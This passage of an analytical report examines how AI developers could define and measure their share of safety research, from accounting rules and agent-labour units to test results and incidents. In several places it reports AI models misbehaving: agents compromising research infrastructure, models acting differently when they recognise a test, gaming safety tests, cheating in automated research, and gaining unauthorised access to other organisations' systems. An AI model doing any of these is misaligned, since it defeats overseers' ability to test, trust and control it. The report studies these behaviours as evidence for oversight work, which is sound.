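The OECD recommends three steps for justifying that marker, particularly at the highest score. The project's documents should describe the risk using sound evidence, state the intention to address it, and show a direct link between the risk and specific activities. This would be a good standard for safety research because it requires more than the word "safety" in a proposal. Researchers studying models that deceive their overseers would have to explain why they expect such deception and which experiments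 would help to detect or prevent it.

The handbook also lists what is likely to score 0, including mere compliance with environmental law, common-sense technology such as efficient lighting, and token gestures such as planting a green roof while refitting a school. The OECD's guidance excludes the most carbon-intensive activities, such as generating power from fossil fuels, from the category for reducing emissions, even when they are linked to a project that cuts emissions. An equivalent rule would stop a developer from counting the training of a more capable model as safety work on the grounds that safety researchers want to study it.

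One exclusion that fits AI developers badly is the rule that an aid project gets no credit for limiting damage it would itself cause. A road project, for example, gets no credit for protecting a wetland from the new road. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most safety work at AI developers, because that work concerns dangers from their own models. That would defeat the purpose of a safety share, which is to show how much effort goes into controlling those dangers. Some critics might still welcome the exclusion, on the grounds that a company should not get credit for limiting dangers it creates.

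### Why a marker is not an amount

The markers describe a project's aims but don't measure how much of its money goes toward them. Countries nevertheless use them to calculate funding amounts. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Rio marker data* (2022) covers the percentages that donors apply to marked projects when they report to the UN conventions. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that 18 of the survey's 23 respondents based their climate reports to the United Nations on the markers.

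Those percentages can matter more than the markers. Suppose a donor has one €10 million project with a principal climate aim and three €20 million projects with a significant one. It would report €70 million if it counted all four in full, €34 million if it counted the three at 40 percent, and €10 million if it left the three out.

This leaves plenty of room for over-reporting, because a country that has promised climate finance benefits from both a generous score and a generous percentage. The clearest measurement comes from the European Court of Auditors, which recounted the European Union's own budget and found that the EU, using a similar three-level scale, had overstated the climate share by about seven percentage points. Most of that budget was not aid, so the recount does not give an error rate for aid projects.

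The OECD has tried to make scoring more consistent. It proposed a table of guidance for each sector, saying the aim was to reduce "the room for interpretation". It also flags projects for revision if their titles and descriptions show no clear link to an environmental aim. This check can catch careless scores, but an official who knows what the reviewers look for can write a description that passes.

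A project can also have several aims. To calculate total climate aid, the OECD adds the projects marked for reducing emissions to those marked for adapting to climate change, then subtracts those marked for both. A developer that tagged projects for both alignment and security would need to do the same to avoid counting them twice.

### Three projects under these rules

An imaginary developer has three projects. In the first, researchers look inside a model for activity that appears when it deceives people, without knowing whether they will find any. In the second, engineers update a classifier that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They collect new jailbreaks and retrain the classifier by the usual method. In the third, a team trains a new chatbot using feedback from people who compare its responses, and a tenth of the comparisons concern dangerous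 requests.

| Rule | Interpretability study | Classifier update | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frascati criteria | R&D | Routine, unless it needs a new method | R&D where the method or result is uncertain |
| Financial accounts | Research expense | Probably a running cost | Possibly an asset under IAS 38 once feasible; mostly an expense in the US |
| US research credit | Qualifies if meant to improve a product or process | Probably excluded as debugging | May qualify, apart from style and taste |
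| Primary objective | Safety, if that is why the company funded it | Misuse prevention, if it counts as research at all | Product |
| Rio-style marker | Principal | Principal, or 0 if avoiding harm does not count | Significant, if safety changed the design |

The interpretability study is clearly research, but it may not qualify for the US credit if the researchers only want to understand deception and have no product or process in mind. The less commercial a safety project is, the harder it may be to claim the credit, so a list of projects that received it would be a poor starting point for identifying safety research.

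A routine update to the classifier is not research under either the statistical or the tax rules. The work could qualify under both if the usual method stopped working and the engineers had to test several new designs, as Anthropic's researchers did when attackers learned to disguise harmful answers. Although the routine update isn't research, it may prevent more harm that month than the interpretability study does.

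The chatbot is the hardest case. The research rules can identify the uncertain parts of the training, but those parts may concern safety, accuracy or speed. The primary-objective rule counts the whole project as product work, and the Rio-style marker records a safety aim without assigning it a cost. A developer still needs one of the cost-sharing rules to calculate how much of the project's cost counts as safety.

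The rules separate research from routine work better than they separate safety from capability. The Frascati Manual and the tax credit were written for different purposes, but they draw the boundary between research and routine work in similar places. Both rely on things an outsider can look for, such as an unanswered question or a comparison of methods. Separating safety from capability requires using the funder's objective or a marker, and both depend heavily on what the company wrote about its own motives.

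### A draft definition

The parts that transfer can be combined into a definition of dedicated safety research:

1. Before work begins, the person who approves the resources signs a dated record. It names a specific risk from AI, gives the evidence for it, and explains which activities would help to measure or reduce it.
2. Reducing or understanding that risk is the primary purpose. The company would not have funded the project otherwise.
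3. The project meets the five Frascati criteria, and the company keeps its results even if it fails.
4. Training a more capable model does not count, even if safety researchers will study the model.

If the company would have funded a research project anyway but designed it differently because of a stated risk, the project goes into a separate class for shared work. The company reports the full cost of that class, along with the cost of any parts that serve only safety. If it cannot show that safety changed a project's design, the project counts as product work. A later project that adapts the results for another purpose needs its own record.

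Neither research class includes routine operation, such as running classifiers, repeating established tests or retraining a safeguard by a known method. The company can report these costs on a separate line so they stay visible. Routine work done only to meet a legal requirement also goes on that line, but research needed to meet the requirement can still count as research. Otherwise, a new safety law could cause existing safety research to be reclassified as compliance.

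Under this definition, the interpretability study is dedicated safety research, provided the record exists. The classifier update is an operating cost. The chatbot training is shared work if the dangerous-request data changed the design, and the cost of collecting those data can be listed separately.

The definition will miss some valuable work because it requires researchers to name a risk in advance, and they often start with a vague idea and discover its uses later. They could file a broad record for a short exploratory project and a more specific one when they request more resources. The definition would also leave out any safety benefit from research that began as product work, because it depends on the work's purpose rather than its effect.

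### Adding a safety paragraph to every proposal

The obvious way to game this definition is to write a safety purpose into projects the company wants anyway. Suppose a product team plans to build a coding agent that can work for a whole day. In its proposal, the team argues that agents which forget their instructions may take unauthorised actions, and that better memory over long sessions will reduce this risk. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI has found something similar in its own models.

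The proposal meets the first condition because it names a specific risk and links it to the work, and the third because nobody yet knows how to make the agent remember for that long. If the invented developer classified a tenth of its 48 units of other capability research and training this way, its dedicated safety research and evaluations would rise from 5 to 9.8 percent of all compute without any change in the work.

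The second condition should stop this, since customers want an agent that remembers its instructions and the company would have paid for the project anyway. But the executive only has to sign a statement saying otherwise. A reviewer could test the statement by looking at how the team measures success. If the team tracks completed tasks and never counts unauthorised actions, the stated purpose is doubtful. An older product plan that includes the project would be stronger evidence. So would a tax claim that describes the work as improving a commercial product, although it wouldn't be conclusive, because companies don't have to state a project's primary purpose to claim the research credit.

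With that evidence, the reviewer could move the project to the shared class, or to product work if safety had not affected the design. A company that prepared its documents carefully might leave no such evidence. The five Frascati criteria would not help the reviewer, because the coding agent is a research project and would meet them under either label.

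## How should the share be measured when AI systems do the research?

Besides defining which projects count as safety research, a developer needs a unit for measuring the work that goes into them. Staff time was a reasonable choice while people did nearly all of that work. But by August 2026, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is roughly one agent running day and night for each full-time researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

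Some researchers use agents far more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use is worth more than $600 a day at customer prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher's more than $7,000. A headcount counts both equally, although one uses nearly 12 times as much agent labour.

Agents also switch tasks easily. The same agent can look for signs of deception in a model in the morning and debug a training run in the afternoon. Large amounts of compute can change purpose almost as quickly. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From then until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute for Astra, then unreleased, went to testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments, and over the next week the chip allocation for models of its class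 fell by a further 59.2 percent. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. A count of job titles would have missed these changes. To catch them, a developer has to label individual jobs and agent sessions by purpose and measure for longer than a week.

### Seven candidate units

In any unit, the safety share is the amount of safety work divided by the total for all AI R&D. The table gives the formula for the amount of work in each unit.

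| Unit | Formula | Records needed | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Sum of tokens produced | Usage logs | Ignores model size; retries add to the count |
| Inference compute | Tokens × compute per token | Usage logs and the model behind each session | More efficient models look like less work |
| Agent-hours | Sum of each agent's running time | Start and stop times | Waiting counts as work |
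| Completed tasks | Attempts × success rate | The outcome of each attempt | Small and large tasks count equally |
| Human-equivalent hours | Completed tasks × hours a skilled person would need | Outcomes and time estimates | Estimates are uncertain, and quality varies |
| Money at market prices | Tokens × list price | Usage logs and price lists | Price cuts look like less work |
| Money at internal prices | Chip-hours × internal price | Chip records and internal prices | The company sets the price |

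Tokens are the easiest to count, but a token from a small model counts as much as one from a model that costs many times more to run. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds uses about four times as many tokens as one that succeeds on its first try. A new model may also use more tokens than the one it replaces. According to R&D World, the gains of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, "come at a cost in tokens". A safety team that switched to such a model might appear to be doing more work without finishing anything extra.

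The developer also has to say whether it counts the text that agents read. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, and the system can store and reuse the results of that reading, so counting input can multiply the total with little extra computation. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a dashboard that sensibly reports output tokens separately and includes stored input only in the cost.

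Measuring inference compute accounts for differences in model size. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each number in the model used to produce that token. The weakness of this measure is that better engineering can do the same job with a fraction of the compute, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

Agent-hours are intuitive because they resemble working hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one alignment project took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But an agent may log six hours while only waiting for an experiment to finish. The unit is also changing, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's programming tool was working on its own for longer.

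Counting completed tasks takes results into account, but a team can double its count by splitting each task in two. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge its researchers' tasks and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes are more common in safety research, as seems likely, this method will undercount it.

Human-equivalent hours give more weight to bigger tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has measured how long tasks take people by hiring programmers and timing them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Speeding up a program for testing share-trading strategies took them about eight hours. A developer can't time a person on every task its agents do, so it would have to rely mostly on estimates. The estimates are probably least reliable for open-ended questions, such as whether a model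 is hiding its aims.

Asking staff how much time agents save them would be easier, but METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited problems including the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

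Another problem with human-equivalent hours is that they count work nobody would have paid a person to do. If agents try 100 versions of an experiment, each of which would take a person a day, they get credit for 100 days even if five versions would have answered the question.

A dollar figure at market prices is easy for outsiders to interpret, which may be why OpenAI uses one. But if OpenAI halved its prices, the $600 a day would become $300 with no change in the work. Internal prices avoid this problem but are harder to check.

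### Equal tokens, different shares

Suppose a developer has two streams of agent work in a month, one for safety and one for capability. In each stream, agents attempt 4,000 tasks and produce a billion tokens. The safety agents use an older model that customers can buy for $10 per million tokens. The capability agents use the newest model, which costs customers $50 per million tokens and needs four times as much compute per token. The developer values a chip-hour at $3 internally.

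Suppose safety tasks would each take a skilled person eight hours, and the agents complete 30 percent of them. Capability tasks would each take two hours, and the agents complete 60 percent. The lower success rate on longer tasks is realistic, since Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human more time. The safety agents also run longer because they spend more time waiting for experiments.

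| Unit | Safety | Capability | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 billion | 1 billion | 50% |
| Inference compute | 500 chip-hours | 2,000 chip-hours | 20% |
| Agent-hours | 9,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Completed tasks | 1,200 | 2,400 | 33% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 9,600 | 4,800 | 67% |
| Money at market prices | $10,000 | $50,000 | 17% |
| Money at internal prices | $1,500 | $6,000 | 20% |

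The developer could truthfully put safety's share of its automated research labour at either a sixth or two-thirds. The lower figure is based on what the agents would cost a customer, and the higher one on how much human work they replaced, if the estimates are right.

Some of these shares also depend heavily on prices or review standards. If the newest model's price fell to $25, safety's share at market prices would rise from 17 to 29 percent. If stricter reviewers accepted only 10 percent of the safety results instead of 30 percent, safety's share of human-equivalent hours would fall from 67 to 40 percent. The share of inference compute would stay at 20 percent in both cases, so it is a better way to track how a developer allocates its agents, though it doesn't measure whether they achieve anything.

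### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the work after a person gives it a broad instruction, and the person oversees it. Mint reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

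Anthropic based the index on internal work records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. The 26 percent is therefore a share of the work those records describe, and it can't be used as a share of tokens, hours or compute. It also covers all AI R&D. The news reports give no separate index figure for safety work, so readers can't tell whether Claude leads a larger or smaller share of safety research than of AI R&D overall.

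Anthropic separates safety from capability work only in its figures for compute. In one week in July, safety received about 6 percent of all R&D compute and about 12 percent of the AI-driven part. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes the safety category as work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and called its figures conservative for that reason. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic treated uneven splits, so a project that it considered 60 percent safety could have gone entirely into the safety total.

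The two percentages can be combined. If a fraction f of Anthropic's R&D compute was AI-driven, then AI-driven safety work used 12% × f of the total. Dividing by the 6 percent that went to all safety work gives

AI-driven part of safety compute = (12% × f) / 6% = 2f.

Compute for safety work was therefore about twice as likely to be AI-driven as R&D compute in general, and f was at most about half. The most likely explanation is that much of the remaining compute goes to large training runs, which mainly serve capability. In that case the 12 percent would not show that Anthropic favours safety when it assigns its agents. It also matters whether "AI-driven" covers only the compute that runs the agents or also the experiments they start.

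A developer with tens of thousands of agents has little choice but to let a model label most of their sessions by purpose. Anthropic has already analysed about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool without exposing users' private data, so labelling on this scale looks practical. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even a fairly accurate rater can produce a misleading share, because safety sessions are rare. Suppose that 6 percent of sessions really are safety work. The rater recognises 90 percent of them and mistakes 5 percent of the other sessions for safety work. It will report

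(90% × 6%) + (5% × 94%) = 10.1%.

Nearly half the sessions in that total are mislabelled. If people check a random sample and find the two error rates, the developer can correct the figure:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate).

The corrected share here is (10.1% − 5%) / (1 − 5% − 10%), or 6 percent. The correction works only if the sample includes sessions the rater did not label as safety, since otherwise nobody would find the safety sessions it missed.

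### OpenAI's measures and the search for a standard

OpenAI's September report is more detailed than Anthropic's index in some ways, but it doesn't give the share that goes to safety. It classifies the tokens that coding agents use into six phases of research, again following a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with technical help and monitoring runs growing markedly, while high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

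The scheme records what agents do but not the purpose of the work. It classifies writing code for a test of deception and writing code for a faster model as "building". Adding a purpose label would let the developer report, for example, that agents do much of the coding in safety research but little of the analysis.

Token counts can also understate the importance of planning, which accounts for only a small fraction of tokens. Anthropic says its most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. A decision to drop an unpromising line of alignment research might take a page of text and save a month of work, but a token count would rank it below a routine debugging session.

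Other publications have proposed common measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for more systematic collection of indicators, because evidence about automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. This would help outsiders follow the pace of capability progress, but perplexity measures the product of research, so it can't show how much labour went to safety.

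### What a large token share can lack

Agents need people to direct and check them, chips for their experiments, and a good model to run on. A safety team with plenty of tokens may still produce little research if it is short of these.

Human review is already a constraint. According to The Next Web, reviewing code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it, an instance of Amdahl's law. If agents make a fraction p of a project k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

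1 / [(1 − p) + p/k].

If agents speed up 80 percent of the work tenfold, the project finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents were instant, it would finish at most five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20 percent.

Longer tasks usually need more human involvement than a final check. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more demanding test in a 2026 study, which MINT Research also describes. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars in compute and the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Each attempt would still have counted as several days of research if measured in agent-hours.

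Safety research may need more human review than capability research. Researchers can usually use a score to confirm that a training method is faster, but someone has to judge whether an experiment shows that a model isn't deceiving its overseers. Human review time is also scarce in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, where automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and escalate about 50 to people.

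Experiment compute can be just as limiting, since agents can write proposals much faster than a cluster can run them. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Suppose each finished safety result takes 50 agent-hours, 10 hours of human direction and review, and 200 chip-hours of experiments. The number of results is at most

min(agent-hours / 50, human hours / 10, chip-hours / 200).

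With 20,000 agent-hours, 1,000 human hours and 10,000 chip-hours, a team has enough agent labour for 400 results and enough human time for 100, but enough chips for only 50. Doubling its chips would therefore double its output, but adding agents would not increase it. Real research is more flexible, because a team can run smaller experiments or let other agents do some of the review.

Access to the newest model can matter more than the number of tokens a safety team uses. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 52.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 24.7 percent for Fable 5, according to R&D World. A safety team left on the older model could attempt the same number of such tasks as a team using the newer one and complete fewer than half as many. This is the main reason to take seriously Anthropic's 14-day rule, which lets safety researchers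 use a new frontier model before capability researchers do. How much they gain depends on whether they also have chips and reviewers available during those two weeks.

Some evidence weighs against severe bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on extensive access to the company. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

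That finding measures capability progress across Anthropic's research as a whole, so it is weak evidence about a safety team that has to compete for chips and reviewers inside the company. Readers also can't examine the reasoning, because Anthropic had the bottleneck analysis redacted, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

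### Which measures to report together

No single unit covers both the labour and the inputs it depends on. A developer could give a reasonable picture with five measures, each covering a full quarter:

1. Inference compute used by research agents, in chip-hours.
2. Compute used for experiments and training, in chip-hours.
3. Human time spent directing and reviewing agents, in full-time equivalents.
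4. Research use of the newest model in its first month inside the company, in chip-hours.
5. The proportion of finished tasks that human reviewers accept, from a random sample, with an estimate of how long a person would have needed for each.

The developer would divide the first four among dedicated safety research, shared work and everything else, and report the acceptance rate separately for each class. Chip-hours are the best unit for agents because they account for model size and can be added to the compute used for experiments. The developer would still need to note the type of chip, and to note when a more efficient model does the same work in fewer chip-hours. Tokens and market prices would add little. Human-equivalent hours should be estimated only for the sample, where reviewers can look at each task, because a company-wide total would look far more precise than it is.

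Publishing these shares should reveal fairly little that a company needs to keep secret. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A percentage of chip-hours helps competitors much less than a description of the experiments, and Anthropic has already published such a percentage for a single week.

Reporting the measures together also reveals imbalances. If safety had 12 percent of agent compute but 2 percent of experiment compute, its agents might be short of chips, or they might be doing interpretability research on small models, which needs few chips. A record of how long safety teams waited for chips, and how many of their requests the company refused, would help distinguish these cases.

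## Are results better evidence than spending?

Even complete figures for chips, agents and review time would show only how much work a developer assigned to safety, not whether its models became safer. A developer could fairly object that safer models matter more than the amount of work.

### The case for each

People outside the company bear the risk, and a large safety budget does not protect them if the models still break into other organisations' systems. A company can also spend money on projects that achieve nothing, while a cheap method may work very well, as with Anthropic's newest classifiers.

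Spending more may sometimes not help at all. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, said that alignment does not suffer from a lack of resources or effort, and thezvi quotes him as saying "we don't know how". This also weakens the case for relying on results. If nobody knows how to align much more capable models, no test result can yet show that a developer has done it, and research into how to do it is one of the few things an observer can compare.

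Another reason to look at inputs is that tests can miss rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent tests, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures a day for a developer whose agents run a million sessions a day. Tests also can't measure failures that will appear only in models not yet built. The most convincing evidence of a bad result is often the harm itself, but outsiders can compare developers' efforts before any harm occurs.

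### When models recognise a test

Test results are harder to interpret when a model realises it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

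The results seem to depend on what the model guesses the test is for. Models that correctly guessed they should respect warnings did so 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions respected warnings only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

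Other models behave better when they know they are being tested. In a small and tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that telling the model in one sentence that the task measured agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but barely affected its predecessor. A developer's test scores could therefore improve from one model to the next because the new model is better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

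### Do safety scores just measure capability?

A safety score can also rise just because the model is more capable. In their 2024 study of "safetywashing", Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They first collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread.

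They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. With these weights written as PC₁, a model's capability score is its row of the table multiplied by the weights:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results. For example, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

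Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation adds little to what they already measure. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

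| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
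| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Even for a single property, the choice of metric can determine whether a benchmark does this. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 70 percent confident and is right 70 percent of the time, while another is always 95 percent confident and is right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) are 0.21 and about 0.05. A developer that reported the Brier score as a measure of calibration could improve it just by making its model more accurate.

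When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, an improvement is weak evidence of safety effort, because the developer would probably have got it anyway by building a better model. The improvement still matters, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods does less of that particular harm. Sycophancy scores are better evidence. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so a developer whose best model flatters users less than rival models do has probably worked on the problem.

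These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from general performance but had come to track it. Applying the method to current models therefore requires recalculating the correlations. Ren and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they dismiss alignment theory as counterproductive. Their "alignment" benchmarks measured which answers people prefer, and few people worried about deceptive models would accept that as a test of deception.

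### Automated researchers against 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that cheap safety work can produce measurable results. The researchers gave AI agents ten failures to reduce in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

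For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the part of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

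The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

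For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, so the researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison.

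The agents also had an advantage from noise. Their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and some methods will score well by chance. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The comparison in Anthropic's chart also favors the agents. On deception, their best method closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea, which implies that this idea closed about two-thirds of the gap.

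The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none became a reported result. The researchers also caution that benchmarks are only a proxy for behaviour in real use, that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that they did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training. The strongest researchers at frontier developers might also have produced better ideas than the 28 participants.

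### What an hour of safety work is worth

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, plus roughly $100 for chips at $3 an hour each. One human idea could cost up to $1,200. These figures exclude monitoring, scoring, and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks. Even so, a developer that gave such work to agents could report both lower safety spending and better results.

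For these failures, a researcher with an extra hour would probably achieve more by building a better test than by proposing another training method. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find methods that worked more widely, so someone has to assemble a varied set of benchmarks. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference across 30 pairs of runs.

The value of an hour could be very different where nobody has a reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to supervise and may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was aligned. Adding agent-hours to such work could even do harm, because more research that looks convincing would increase that false confidence.

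Efficiency claims need the same care. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten failures, while the released model scored 72 percent. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the experiment targeted and measured only those ten failures. The result therefore doesn't show that a company could cut its alignment budget by a factor of 15,000 without losing other benefits of the full procedure.

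### Incidents and outside tests

Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but serious ones are rare enough for luck to matter a great deal. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and a careless one 30 percent. An observer who initially considers both types equally likely, and sees a year without an incident, should put the probability that the developer is careful at

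0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent.

An observer can learn very little from a year with few reported incidents. The number reported also depends on how hard the developer looks and how much it discloses. If it detects twice the proportion of incidents, it will report twice as many even though its models are no more dangerous. Serious incidents can still reveal problems that tests missed. After its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

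With independent tests, the developer doesn't choose which results to publish, and luck matters less if the testers run them often enough. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but a single scenario could explain the difference between Astra's 0.8 percent and the 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, so such rankings depend on which failures the testers choose to measure. Developers can also train their models for tests they know about.

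Some outcome evidence is hard to interpret without knowing the inputs behind it. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for ways its models misbehave. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. If one developer finds ten problems and another finds two, the first may have worse models or may have searched five times as hard.

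### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. For an AI model, the argument might be that a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and that monitoring catches 90 percent of those that get through. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.1 percent of dangerous requests would succeed. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitoring, 1 percent would succeed.

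A critic can find an assumption in a safety case and ask for a test of it, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a bare score or a spending total. A safety case also reflects effort, since a developer has to do a lot of testing to support a detailed argument. But the developer usually writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence, and a long document may still miss the failure that matters.

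### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded the companies. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The other five companies got a D− or an F.

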